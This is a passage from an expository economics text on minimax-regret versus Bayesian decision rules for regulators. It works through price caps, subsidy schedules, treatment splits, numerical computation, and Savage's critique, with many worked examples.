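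The lottery also requires a regulator who will stick to the result. If the draw produces a cap of 0.1, the maximum regret is 0.9, and a regulator who applied minimax regret again would discard that cap and redraw. Guo and Shmaya (2023) run into the same difficulty in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, where a principal must approve or reject what an agent proposes, as when a firm brings a merger to an antitrust authority. They calculate regret from the expected payoff, before any draw. If the agent can propose only one project, the best rule is to approve any project that is good enough for the principal and to approve the others with a probability that falls as the agent's own gain rises. Once a project has been proposed, rejecting it is a mistake if it would do some good. But without the risk of rejection, the agent would propose its own favorite and hide projects that are better for the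 principal. An antitrust authority that blocked a merger it considered beneficial because of a lottery would have a hard time defending the decision in court.

A regulator of many separate markets with the same unknown cost doesn't have to draw a cap at random. It can set different caps in different markets, in the proportions that the density gives. Average regret across the markets is then 0.368, although consumers in some markets do much worse than in others.

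### Adopting a technology for part of a population

The same idea applies to a new treatment or product that a planner can give to some people and withhold from others. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, write regret in terms of τ, the average net effect per person, and δ, the share of the population that gets the treatment or product. If τ is positive, everyone should get it, and regret is τ(1 − δ). If τ is negative, nobody should, and regret is |τ|δ.

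Suppose the planner knows only that τ is somewhere between −2 and +6. The largest regret from holding back is 6(1 − δ), and the largest from going ahead is 2δ. They are equal when

δ = 6/(6 + 2) = 3/4,

and the maximum regret is then 1.5 per person. Treating everyone has a maximum regret of 2, and treating no one has 6. More generally, if the effect lies between −L and +U, the share is U/(U + L) and the maximum regret is UL/(U + L). The formula assumes that the effect on one person doesn't depend on how many others get the technology, which would be wrong for a vaccine.

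The split does not require a lottery over policies, so the guarantee of 1.5 still holds after the planner has acted. The planner uses a lottery only to choose who is in the 3/4.

A Bayesian whose welfare is the sum of the individual effects treats everyone or no one. Expected welfare is δ times the expected effect, so the best share is 1 if the expected effect is positive and 0 if it is negative. A Bayesian who expects an average effect of +2 would expect the 3/4 rule to lose 0.5 per person compared with treating everyone. The all-or-none result depends on regret counting in proportion to its size. Kitagawa and colleagues show that Bayesian rules generally split the population too if the planner minimizes average squared regret. With even odds on −2 and +6, for example, the best share is 90%.

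Manski, who started the modern literature on treatment choice, has long argued for splitting, or giving the technology to only part of the population, as a form of diversification. The planner could adopt something harmful or pass up something good, and a split limits the damage from either mistake. It also lets the planner compare people with and without the technology and adjust the share as results come in.

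The obvious objection is that people with identical prospects get different treatment. If the effect turns out to be −2, three quarters of the population are harmed, and if it is +6, one quarter miss the benefit. Manski answers that random assignment treats people equally beforehand, because everyone has the same chance of treatment. Governments already accept that kind of equality in jury service and random tax audits, but it is much less clear that people would accept it for access to a medicine. A planner who insists on the same treatment for everyone can still use minimax regret, and in the example would treat the whole population. This raises the maximum regret from 1.5 to 2 per person.

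### Finding the rule by computer

In most problems there is no formula for the minimax-regret rule. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, compute it by having the two players in the game against nature take turns. Their method adapts an algorithm that Julia Robinson analyzed in 1951:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the state in which the current policy has the largest expected regret, and add it to a running record of nature's choices.
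3. Treat that record as a prior, and find the policy with the smallest expected regret under it.
4. Mix that policy into the current one, with a weight that shrinks as the rounds go on, and return to step 2.

In the regret table for the new product, for example, we can start with limited release, which has its highest regret in the beneficial state. Permission is best in that state, so the policy becomes an even mixture of limited release and permission. That mixture has its highest regret in the harmful state, so the record of worst states is now half beneficial and half harmful. With that record as the prior, limited release is best, with an expected regret of 40. Adding limited release to the mixture raises its probability to 2/3, close to the exact 5/7, and the policy's maximum regret is 46.7.

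For any prior, the lowest achievable expected regret is a lower limit on the minimax regret, and the maximum regret of any policy is an upper limit. After three rounds, these limits are 40 and 46.7, and the minimax regret is 42.9. The gap between the limits closes as the rounds continue, but the current policy can get worse from one round to the next, so Guggenberger and Huang keep the best one found so far.

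The main difficulty is usually the number of possible policies. One of their tests concerns a planner who sees trial results for 300 people on each of two treatments and needs a rule that covers every possible result. Even after they use the symmetry of the problem, there are about 10^13,637 rules without randomization. The algorithm doesn't have to list them, because Bayes' rule gives the best response to any prior one trial result at a time. After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer, it found a rule with a computed maximum regret of 0.006939. This is slightly below the known minimum of 0.006940 because the program looks for the worst state only on a grid. That search is the slow step, and the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of treatments.

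### In what sense the criterion is Bayesian

The algorithm finds a minimax-regret rule by solving a sequence of Bayesian problems, and the rule it converges to is optimal for a Bayesian with the least favourable prior. So if a regulator uses minimax regret and is willing to randomize, the resulting rule is optimal under at least one prior, and not every Bayesian would have to call it a mistake.

But a Bayesian with that prior need not choose the minimax-regret rule. In the price-cap example, all caps between 0 and 0.632 are equally good under the least favourable prior. A Bayesian could therefore set the cap at 0, which only a firm with no costs would accept. Expected regret would be 1/e, the same as for the random cap, but maximum regret would be almost 1. In the treatment example, the least favourable prior puts probability 3/4 on an effect of −2 and 1/4 on an effect of +6. The expected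 effect is zero, so a Bayesian is indifferent among all shares from none to everyone. The minimax-regret share of 3/4 comes only from requiring regret to be the same at both extremes.

The name "least favourable" can also mislead. Suppose costs have a true distribution, and compare the random cap with the cap chosen by a regulator who knows this distribution but not the individual firm's cost. If the true distribution is the least favourable one, the random cap loses nothing by this comparison, since both caps have an expected regret of 1/e. It loses most when the distribution is concentrated on a single cost, because a regulator who knows the distribution then knows the cost. For the same reason, measuring regret against a regulator who knows only the distribution does not change the minimax-regret rule. Savage proves this in answer to Wald's suggestion that having no prior should be equivalent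 to having a completely unknown one.

The strongest reason for not calling the criterion Bayesian is that the least favourable prior is calculated from the payoffs, whereas a Bayesian's prior describes what the regulator believes about the technology and doesn't depend on the payoffs. Suppose the price-cap regulator decides to value a pound of profit half as much as a pound gained by consumers. The firm hasn't changed, but the least favourable prior's probability of a firm with no costs rises from 0.37 to 0.5, and the highest cost it allows for rises from 0.63 to 0.75.

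In the treatment example, the least favourable prior even moves in the wrong direction. If new research shows that the technology could do as much good as +10 per person, rather than +6, the minimax-regret share rises from 3/4 to 5/6, which seems sensible. But the prior probability of the good outcome falls from 1/4 to 1/6, because the expected effect must stay at zero. Learning that a technology might do more good than expected is no reason to think it less likely to work.

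## What rule results when the regulator knows neither demand nor costs?

In the price-cap example, all consumers valued the product equally and the regulator was unsure only about the firm's fixed cost. Most regulators are unsure about demand as well. Baron and Myerson's Bayesian solution covers a firm with one unknown cost and a known demand curve, and attempts to extend it to several unknowns have led to complicated answers. Guo and Shmaya's minimax-regret rule allows for almost any demand and any costs, but can still be stated in one line.

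### The Bayesian rule with one unknown

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator asks the firm for its cost and makes the price and the subsidy depend on the answer. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a version with two possible costs. The marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, is low (L) with probability φ and high (H) otherwise. A regulator who knew the marginal cost would set the price equal to it and pay the firm its fixed cost, which would leave the firm no profit.

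An uninformed regulator cannot do that, because a low-cost firm would report a high cost and pocket the difference on every unit. To get an honest report, the regulator has to let the low-cost firm keep as much as it could gain by lying, which is H − L times the quantity sold at the high-cost price. Raising that price reduces the quantity and with it the low-cost firm's profit. The drawback is that consumers buy too little whenever the firm's cost really is high. The best compromise is

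price for a low-cost firm = L,

price for a high-cost firm = H + (1 − α) × φ/(1 − φ) × (H − L),

where α is again the weight on the firm's profit. Suppose that a share 1 − p of consumers buys at price p, that the two costs are 0.2 and 0.4 with even odds, and that α is 0. The high-cost firm's price is then 0.6 instead of 0.4. This cuts the low-cost firm's profit from 0.12 to 0.08, and it loses 0.02 of surplus when the cost is high. On average the regulator gains 0.01.

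When the cost c can take any value in a range, the rule becomes

price = c + (1 − α)F(c)/f(c),

provided that F/f rises with cost. F is again the distribution of the firm's cost and f its density, so the right side is the virtual cost from the price-cap example, with the allowance for lower-cost firms' profit multiplied by 1 − α. A higher price at c lowers the profit of every firm with a cost below c, so the markup grows with F(c). It also loses sales if the cost is exactly c, so the markup shrinks as f(c) grows. If all costs from 0 to 1 are equally likely, F/f equals c and the price is (2 − α)c, which is twice the cost for a regulator who cares only about consumers. If α is 1, the regulator has no reason to limit profit and sets the price equal to cost. In that case the regulator can simply hand the firm the whole consumer surplus as a payment, and the firm will choose the efficient price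 by itself.

### Why several unknowns are hard for a Bayesian

The Bayesian rule depends heavily on what the regulator doesn't know. If only demand is unknown, there may be no problem. A regulator who knows that each unit costs c can set the price at c and pay the firm's fixed cost, whatever the demand. Lewis and Sappington, in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988), extend this result to firms whose marginal cost rises with output. If marginal cost falls with output, the regulator can't use the firm's knowledge of demand and sets a single price for all levels of demand.

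A second unknown cost can even help the regulator. Suppose that in the example above the firm with the low marginal cost has a higher fixed cost, as it might if it had bought better machinery. If it reports a high marginal cost, it also understates its fixed cost. When the gap in fixed costs is between 0.12 and 0.16, neither firm gains by lying, and the regulator does as well as if it were fully informed. With a smaller gap, the high-cost firm's price is above its marginal cost, as before, and with a larger gap, the low-cost firm's price is below its marginal cost.

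Regulation is harder when the firm sells two products. If each product can have a high or a low cost, there are four kinds of firm, and the rule must ensure that none of them gains by posing as any of the other three. That makes twelve conditions, compared with two for a single product. When only one cost is unknown, firms can be ranked by cost, and the regulator only has to keep them from overstating it. There is no such ranking with two unknown costs, and Armstrong and Sappington show that the best rule depends on how the costs are correlated. If a low cost for one product is at least twice as likely when the other product's cost is low as when it is high, the regulator can apply Baron and Myerson's rule to each product separately. Otherwise the price of one product has to depend on the reported cost of the other.

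When both demand and cost are unknown, the best Bayesian price is sometimes below cost, because a low price discourages the firm from exaggerating demand. The solution is hard to get right. *Regulating a monopolist with unknown demand and cost functions* (1997) reports a possible difficulty in Lewis and Sappington's analysis and replaces their model with one that has a few discrete types.

The Bayesian approach requires a prior. This is a single probability when there are two possible costs, but when the demand and cost curves are both unknown, it is a distribution over pairs of curves, including how the two are likely to vary together. Guo and Shmaya (2019) object that such a prior is hard to specify, and that even with one, nobody knows the best policy in general.

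### The same problem without a prior

In Guo and Shmaya's model, each consumer buys at most one unit. Consumers are ordered from those who value the product most to those who value it least, and P(z) is its value to the consumer at position z, where z runs from 0 to 1. The regulator knows that nobody values the product above v. The cost function can be any function that does not fall as output rises.

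The regulator announces a schedule that fixes the firm's total revenue for each quantity q and price p. If this is more than the firm earns from sales, consumers pay the difference as a subsidy through their taxes, and if it is less, they receive the difference. Asking the firm to report its demand and costs would add nothing, because any fixed rule based on reports has the same effect as some revenue schedule. But a firm that sells q units at price p proves that at least q consumers value the product at p or more. Baron and Myerson's regulator already knows the demand curve, so it learns nothing from the price.

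An informed regulator would have the firm produce the efficient quantity and pay it exactly its cost. Consumers would then get the whole of the largest possible surplus. No policy can beat that, since a pound of profit never counts for more than a pound to consumers. The complete-information payoff is therefore the maximum total surplus, whatever α is, and the formula for regret from the price-cap example follows:

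regret = maximum surplus − (consumers' surplus + α × profit)

= maximum surplus − (consumers' surplus + profit) + (1 − α) × profit

= distortion + (1 − α) × profit.

Distortion is the surplus lost because the firm produces too little or too much.

Suppose that v is 1, that consumer values fall evenly from 1 to 0, and that each unit costs 0.3. The efficient output is 0.7, which creates a surplus of 0.245. An unregulated monopolist sells 0.35 at a price of 0.65, earns 0.1225 and causes a distortion of 0.061. The regulator's regret is 0.184 if α = 0, 0.123 if α = 1/2, and 0.061 if α = 1.

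### Two markets that limit every policy

The argument that no fixed schedule can bring the maximum regret below 1/2 in the price-cap example carries over to any α. If every consumer values the product at v and the most a schedule ever pays is k, the regret is (1 − α)k when the firm has no costs and v − k when it has a fixed cost of k and stays out. The two regrets are equal when k = θv, where

θ = 1/(2 − α),

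and both are then (1 − α)/(2 − α) times v. No schedule can have a lower maximum regret than that. When α is 1/2, the figure is 1/3 of v.

When α is 1, the formula gives zero. A regulator who doesn't mind profit could pay the firm v for every unit sold and have no regret in either of these two markets. But that payment would also lead a firm to make a nearly worthless product whenever its unit cost was below v.

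### The third error: paying for too much

Guo and Shmaya show that this danger raises the minimum when α is above 1/2. A numerical example illustrates their proof. Suppose α and v are both 1, and 54% of consumers value the product at 1. The other 46% have lower values, which fall off so that serving more than 54% of consumers at a single price never yields revenue above 0.333. These lower values add up to 0.206. The next step is to find the most that a schedule would pay a firm in this market.

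1. If it is 0.539 or less, a firm with a fixed cost of 0.539 may stay out, although its product is worth 0.745. The regret is 0.206.
2. If it is more than 0.539, and the firm can get it by serving 54% of consumers or fewer, a firm with no costs will do so. The rest go without, and the regret is at least 0.206.
3. If it is more than 0.539, and the firm has to serve more than 54% to get it, consider a different firm that makes the same sales at the same price. Its customers might value the product at no more than they pay, which is 0.333 at most in total, and its fixed cost might equal the payment it receives. It would produce anyway, and the regret is again at least 0.206.

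Every schedule falls under one of the three cases, so no schedule can have a maximum regret below 0.206. The regulator cannot do better because a firm serving eager customers at low cost and a firm serving indifferent customers at high cost can choose the same quantity and price.

The general version replaces 54% with any share q and uses any price p up to θv. It takes the smaller of the loss from paying too little and the loss from paying too much, and then looks for the q and p that make this smaller loss as large as possible:

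minimum = max over q and p of min{ q(1 − θ)v + qp ln(1/q), q(θv − p) }.

When α is 1/2 or less, the best choice is q = 1, and the minimax regret is (1 − α)/(2 − α) times v, as before. Overproduction matters only to regulators who care more about efficiency than about who gets the money.

### The rule that reaches the limit

The following schedule has a maximum regret exactly equal to that minimum:

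revenue = min( q × θ × v, q × p + s ).

The rule caps the firm's average revenue at θv per unit, which limits its profit. If the firm charges less than θv, the regulator pays it the difference on every unit, up to a total subsidy of s. The subsidy makes it worthwhile for the firm to serve consumers who can't pay much.

Limiting the subsidy to s also limits the waste. A firm produces only if its revenue covers its cost, and its revenue is at most s more than what its customers paid. Customers pay no more than the product is worth to them, so the cost can exceed that value by at most s.

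Suppose v is 1 and α is 1/2, so that θv is 0.667 and s is 0.333. A firm that sells to 30% of consumers at 0.60 gets a top-up of 0.067 per unit, or 0.02 in total. A firm that sells to everyone at 0.20 would need a top-up of 0.467 per unit to reach 0.667, but it gets 0.333 because s caps the top-up.

| Weight on profit, α | Cap on average revenue | Cap on total subsidy | Maximum regret | Maximum regret with no regulation |
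|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none needed (0 will do) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.368 |

All figures are fractions of v, and the last column is e^(−α). A regulator who does nothing faces the largest loss when a share e^(−α) of consumers would pay v and the others' values decline so that serving them at a lower uniform price adds no revenue. The regulator's rule roughly halves the largest possible loss at each value of α.

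Even so, the rule may not do well in an ordinary market. The next table uses the earlier market, where values fall evenly from 1 to 0 and each unit costs 0.3.

| α | Output (efficient: 0.70) | Firm's profit | Consumers' surplus | Regret | Regret with no regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.184 |
| 1/2 | 0.77 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.143 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.10 | 0.030 | 0.061 |

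With α = 1/2, the regulator would do better here by leaving the monopolist unregulated. The firm collects the full subsidy of 0.333 and produces slightly too much, and consumers pay more in taxes than they gain from the product. With α = 1, consumers lose even more, but the regulator considers this a good result because total surplus is higher. The rule protects against markets much stranger than this one, so a regulator who thought such markets unlikely would not choose it.

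Other schedules can reach the same maximum regret, but Guo and Shmaya prove that they must all closely resemble this one. None pays more than θv per unit on average, at least up to a certain quantity, and none gives a total subsidy above the maximum regret. When α is above 0, they all pay a subsidy in some cases.

A regulator can enforce the first cap by forbidding prices above θv or by taxing away the excess. The two are equivalent when the firm's average cost falls with output, as economists usually assume for a monopoly. If costs rise steeply, a price cap can leave customers unserved. Suppose every consumer would pay v, the cap is v/2, and total cost is vq²/2. The firm serves only half the market, because beyond that point each additional unit would cost more than v/2 to produce.

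### What extra knowledge changes

A regulator who learns that the firm has a fixed cost plus a constant cost per unit, or that its average cost falls with output, should keep the same rule, because the proof that no schedule can do better uses only firms with a fixed cost and no cost per unit. Knowing the level of the costs would matter, but Guo and Shmaya leave that case open.

Knowing more about demand changes the rule. If the regulator knows that the demand curve lies between two given curves, the firm gets the value that its sales prove its customers received, plus an allowance that shrinks as output grows. The total is capped at the fraction θ of the largest value that its customers could have received.

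A plain price cap of θv is enough if the lowest consumer value is at least θ times the highest. The firm then has little reason to serve only the few consumers who value the product most, so the regulator does not need to pay it to serve the rest. If every consumer values the product at 80% of v or more, a price cap suffices for any α up to 0.75. When α = 0, a price cap always suffices.

If the regulator knows the demand curve exactly, as Baron and Myerson assume, the firm's revenue is simply the fraction θ of the total value of its output to consumers. The firm never overproduces, because a unit worth less than it costs would bring in only part of its value. The maximum regret is (1 − α)/(2 − α) times the value of serving everyone, so it is zero when α is 1.

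Under this version, a firm with a constant cost c per unit and no fixed cost expands until θP(q) = c, so its last customer values the product at (2 − α)c. Baron and Myerson's formula gives the same price when all costs from zero upwards are equally likely. In the market where values fall evenly and c is 0.3, both rules give an output of 0.4 when α is 0. The firm's profit is also the same, as long as the range of possible costs extends far enough. So for this kind of firm, the minimax-regret regulator acts like a Bayesian with a uniform prior over costs, and a Bayesian with any other prior would choose a different schedule.

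The two rules no longer match when there are fixed costs. Baron and Myerson's regulator knows the fixed cost and pays it. Guo and Shmaya's regulator doesn't know it and pays only a fraction of the product's value, so a firm with a high fixed cost may not produce even when it should.

| | Baron and Myerson | Guo and Shmaya |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must know | The demand curve, the form of the cost function, the distribution of the unknown cost, α | The highest value any consumer places on the product, α |
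| What the firm does | Reports its cost | Chooses a quantity and a price |
| What the rule sets | A price and a subsidy for each reported cost | A cap on average revenue, a top-up per unit, a cap on the total top-up |
| Likely errors | Too little output | Too little or too much output |

The minimax-regret rule needs much less information, but it depends entirely on the information it does use. Both caps are proportional to v, so a regulator who doubles the estimate of the highest value doubles the price the firm may charge. Other criteria require an intermediate amount of information. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, keep Baron and Myerson's price but cap it at the highest possible cost, while Bergemann and colleagues judge rules by ratios of payoffs instead of differences.

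### Price caps, feed-in tariffs and what the model leaves out

Regulators began using price caps in the 1980s, and economists usually say the caps became popular because they are simple and reward firms for cutting costs. Guo and Shmaya add that a price cap minimizes maximum regret for a regulator who cares only about consumers. This is a reason a cap can be sensible, but it is not evidence that any agency considered regret when choosing one.

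Guo and Shmaya see feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers of renewable electricity a price above the market price, as an example of the top-up per unit. A European Commission report in 2008 judged well-designed feed-in tariffs to be generally the most efficient and effective way of supporting renewable power, and by early 2010 at least 50 countries had them. Spain's tariff had no effective limit on the total subsidy. Around 2007–2009 it drew a surge of investment in solar power, and the payments reached as much as $26.4 billion. The government suspended the tariff after a backlash from taxpayers. Guo and Shmaya conclude that Spain should have capped the total subsidy, and note that Germany did something similar by cutting its rates when new capacity exceeded its target.

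Spain illustrates the third error well but is weak support for the criterion. The model has a single firm with market power, whereas a tariff open to anyone who installs solar panels attracts many firms. A finance ministry with an ordinary budget limit would also have avoided the overrun, and so would a Bayesian regulator who gave some weight to the possibility that panel prices would fall rapidly.

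The same mathematics applies to an employer with power over wages. The cap on average revenue becomes a minimum wage, and the top-up becomes a wage subsidy like the US Earned Income Tax Credit.

The most serious limitation that Guo and Shmaya state is their assumption that a pound of subsidy costs taxpayers exactly a pound. In practice, taxes also discourage work and investment, and Armstrong and Sappington cite estimates that this adds about 30 pence per pound in developed countries and well over a pound in poorer ones. At α = 1/2, the largest subsidy the rule allows is a third of v. At 30 pence per pound, it would cost society a further tenth of v, which the model's regret does not include. A regulator who uses only a price cap does not have this problem.

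The model also assumes that the firm charges everyone the same price. If it could charge each consumer what the product is worth to them, its revenue would reveal the total value, and the simple rule for a known demand curve would apply. Guo and Shmaya leave open the cases in between, such as a fixed charge plus a price per unit.

### An unknown production function inside a firm

Hu and colleagues model a company whose headquarters does not know how much a project will produce at each level of investment, and they derive a spending cap. They also work out when it helps to pay the manager for restraint.

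Suppose the budget is 100, the best possible project would return two dollars for each dollar invested, and running the project is worth up to a dollar to the manager for each dollar spent. If headquarters cannot pay the manager, the best cap on investment is 50 and the maximum regret is 50. When payments are possible, headquarters pays the manager about 20 for investing nothing, reduces the payment as investment rises, and pays nothing at the cap. A manager with a poor project then has a reason to stop early, so headquarters can raise the cap to about 65, and the maximum regret falls to about 35.

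Payments stop helping when the manager's enjoyment of spending may be too great. A manager with an excellent project and no taste for spending can then make the same choices as one with a worthless project and a great taste for spending, so headquarters cannot use payments based on spending to tell them apart. Restraint can also cost too much. If the manager gets two dollars or more of enjoyment from each dollar spent, headquarters would have to pay at least a dollar to get the manager to spend a dollar less.

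## What speaks for and against doing without a prior?

Guo and Shmaya's approach to regulating a monopoly doesn't require the regulator to formulate a prior. Supporters of doing without one doubt that anyone can supply a trustworthy prior. Bayesians answer that a regulator who doesn't try to form one discards information and gives up consistency.

### Where the probabilities would come from

Most probabilities come from a record of similar cases, and a new technology has no such record. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists scarce early information as one of the features that set emerging technologies apart. Another is that they keep changing, so any record that builds up soon goes out of date.

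The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both argued in 1921 that some events have no calculable probability. Economists now call a situation "Knightian uncertainty" when people can list the possible outcomes but can't attach probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives three reasons why regulators may face it. The event may be unique, the parts of a system may interact in ways nobody can foresee, or too many factors may affect the outcome, as with the popularity of a new song.

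Asking experts doesn't always help. Sunstein asks whether the probability that artificial intelligence will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for a Bayesian to choose. Climate science has far more data, but Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports that several dozen groups run their own climate models and that nobody has been able to identify the best one. Researchers usually average the models, partly because the average has predicted past climate better than the typical single model. Manski points out that this follows from algebra, because the squared error of an average can never exceed the average squared error. The good record of averages therefore does not show that the weights are right.

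Manski mainly objects to false precision. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he classified the ways analysts claim more certainty than their evidence supports. One is "dueling certitudes", where experts make contradictory exact predictions because they start from different assumptions. Manski blames incentives, since scientists reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. He concluded in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020) that reporting with such certainty has at most limited appeal and should not be general practice.

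Suppose researchers follow 80% of the patients on a new drug to the end of a trial, and 60% of those recover. The recovery rate among all patients is 48% if none of the dropouts recovered and 68% if all of them did. Researchers commonly assume that the dropouts did as well as the other patients and report 60%. He would report the range instead. A bigger trial would not narrow it if a fifth of the patients still dropped out.

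If the established drug cures 59%, the researcher who reports a 60% cure rate for the new drug recommends switching. A minimax-regret regulator who must treat everyone alike keeps the old drug, because switching could lower the cure rate by up to 11 percentage points, while staying could forgo a gain of at most 9. A Bayesian can object that this regulator acts exactly like someone who believes that half of the dropouts recovered, and that there is no more evidence for a recovery rate of one half among them than for 60%. The regulator can still defend the choice without claiming to know what happened to the dropouts.

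### The Bayesian replies

Bayesians deny that a prior has to come from a record of past outcomes. For Savage, a probability is a feature of a person's choices, and an observer can discover it by offering a bet. In his example, someone is about to break two eggs, one brown and one white, and will win a dollar if the egg they bet on is good. If they bet on the brown egg, they judge it more likely to be good. An observer could put a number on that judgment by replacing the white egg with a lottery of known odds and varying the odds until the person is indifferent between the two bets.

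Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty altogether, because he thought we can treat people as if they had a probability for everything. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, which doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. Sunstein also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who says that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

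A better reply is that experts can build a probability from parts that do have precedents. Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) defends estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI this way. A forecaster can multiply the chance that AI far outstrips human abilities, the chance that its goals then conflict with ours, and the chance that the conflict ends in extinction. Existing AI systems and the history of species that humans have displaced offer some guidance on each. But errors in these estimates also multiply. Chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 give a risk of 10%, while halving all three gives 1.25%.

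The regulator may not need an exact figure, though. In the example of the new product that may be harmful, mixed or beneficial, if the probability of the mixed state is fixed at 20%, outright permission has the highest expected payoff as long as the probability of harm is below about 34%. Experts whose estimates of that probability range from 2% to 30% would therefore all recommend the same policy. If their estimates range from 20% to 40%, the test doesn't settle the choice, but the regulator then knows to investigate whether the probability of harm is above or below about 34%.

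Giving every state the same probability for lack of a reason to do otherwise doesn't work. In the product example, this rule favors limited release. If the regulator then splits the beneficial state into two, say "beneficial to patients" and "beneficial to doctors", with the same payoffs as before, the rule gives benefit a total probability of one half and favors permission, even though nothing about the product has changed.

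The strongest Bayesian objection is that minimax regret ignores how likely each state is. Savage imagines being offered, in the early 1950s, an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the minimax rule, one would toss a coin to choose a side, as with any even-money bet, but nearly anyone would have bet against obsolescence. Similarly, suppose the product regulator learns that the chance of harm is one in a thousand and that the chance of the mixed state is still 0.2. Minimax regret still selects limited release, whose expected payoff is 26 million dollars, against 73 million for permission. The regulator can avoid this result only by removing the harmful state from the list, as if it were impossible.

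Savage gives a subtler example, which he credits to Herman Rubin. A statistician uses a sample of 100,000 people to estimate the share of a population with some trait, and wants the squared error to be small. The ordinary estimate is the share in the sample. The minimax estimate moves that figure very slightly toward one half. Its expected error is up to about 0.6% smaller when the true share is within 0.04 of one half, and larger otherwise. At a true share of 0.6, its expected error is already 3.5% larger. Savage calculates that a statistician who puts less than an 84% probability on a share between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the ordinary estimate, and most statisticians would. Their preference shows that they hold probabilities, even if they wouldn't write them down.

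Savage still saw a use for the minimax regret rule. He admitted that "an aura of vagueness" surrounds many of his own probabilities, and that he might not trust them enough to risk a large loss. If the maximum regret were small, he could accept it and stop arguing. This defense doesn't apply to the product example, where the maximum regret is 60 million dollars and the best possible gain is 90 million.

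### What consistency requires

Savage's formal case for a prior consists of seven postulates about preferences. Two of them matter most here:

- A person can compare any two options, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- When two options have the same result in some states, the preference between them doesn't depend on what that shared result is.

The second comes from what he calls the sure-thing principle. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property just before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy without waiting to find out.

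Anyone who satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates acts as if maximizing expected payoff under a single prior, with payoffs measured in utility. A regulator who does without a prior must therefore violate at least one of them. Savage meant them as a check on his own decisions, much like logic. He wrote that finding circular preferences in himself made him as uncomfortable as finding contradictions in his beliefs.

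Maximin payoff violates the second postulate. Suppose two policies both yield −20 if a product is harmful, but the first yields 10 and the second 30 if it is not. Their worst payoffs are equal, so a maximin regulator is indifferent between them. If both yielded 50 in the harmful state instead, their worst payoffs would be 10 and 30, and the regulator would prefer the second policy. A minimax-regret regulator prefers the second policy in both cases, because neither policy has any regret in a state where their payoffs are equal.

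Minimax regret violates the first postulate, as three invented policies show.

| Payoff | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy C | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, the regulator could miss out on as much as 3 by choosing A but only 2 by choosing B, so it picks B. By the same calculation it picks C over B, and A over C. These preferences form a cycle, so minimax regret doesn't give a single ranking of the policies, and its choice can depend on which others are available.

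Minimax regret still satisfies weaker requirements, two of which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes from earlier work by Stoye. If the regulator mixes every option with the same fixed policy in the same proportion, the choice stays the same. If there is no state in which a new option is strictly better than all the existing ones, adding it doesn't change the regulator's preferences among them, because it leaves the complete-information payoff the same.

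It is less clear how much weight a regulator should give the postulates. Manski reads Savage's theorem as an interpretation of choices, not as advice. Its probabilities are whatever numbers fit a consistent pattern of choice, and they have "no necessary relationship to an objective reality". A regulator who is certain of a firm's cost but slightly wrong, as in the price-cap example, satisfies every postulate and can still have large regret. Satisfying the postulates rules out some bad decisions, but it doesn't make the regulator's prior better informed.

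The postulates gained their standing in economics partly by accident. Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage* that Savage wrote his book to justify the standard methods of statistics in terms of personal probability, and had to concede that he had failed. Economists nonetheless took his theory as their definition of rational choice. Savage became more critical of minimax rules over time, and in his preface to the 1972 edition he counted them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statisticians he had hoped to vindicate.

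### When the regulator is a group

A regulator is often a committee, and its members may have good priors that differ. Savage's group version of the minimax regret criterion applies when members agree on how good each outcome would be but disagree about the probabilities, and have to act together. His model is a jury, whose members take their values from the law and differ only about the facts. Each member uses their own prior to calculate how much lower each option's expected payoff is than that of their favorite option. The group then picks the option for which the largest of these losses is smallest.

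Suppose the two regulators who disagreed about the new product sit on one committee. The optimist (probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5) wants to permit it, and the worrier (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2) wants to ban it.

| Expected loss (millions of dollars) | Optimist | Worrier | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 26.5 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Limited release | 12.5 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Permit | 0 | 41 | 41 |

The group chooses limited release. It is neither member's first choice, but neither regards it as a disaster, and any other policy on the list would give one of them a loss of at least 26.5. If they drew lots, with a 17% chance of permitting the product outright, each would expect to lose about 10.4. Savage observes that the group rule often equalizes the losses in this way, which may make it seem fair. Guo and Shmaya recommend this reading of minimax regret for policy decisions.

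The group rule uses a prior from each member. It becomes ordinary minimax regret if each member is certain of a different state, because a member who is certain that the product is beneficial, for example, has an expected regret equal to the regret in that state. So a single regulator who uses minimax regret acts like a committee with one member for each state on the list, each certain that their state is the true one.

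Savage's own critique of the rule begins by calling it "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same however many people hold it. A group of 99 optimists and one worrier would still choose limited release. Savage suggests that a democratic group might minimize the average loss instead, which in this example would favor permission once about three quarters of the members were optimists.

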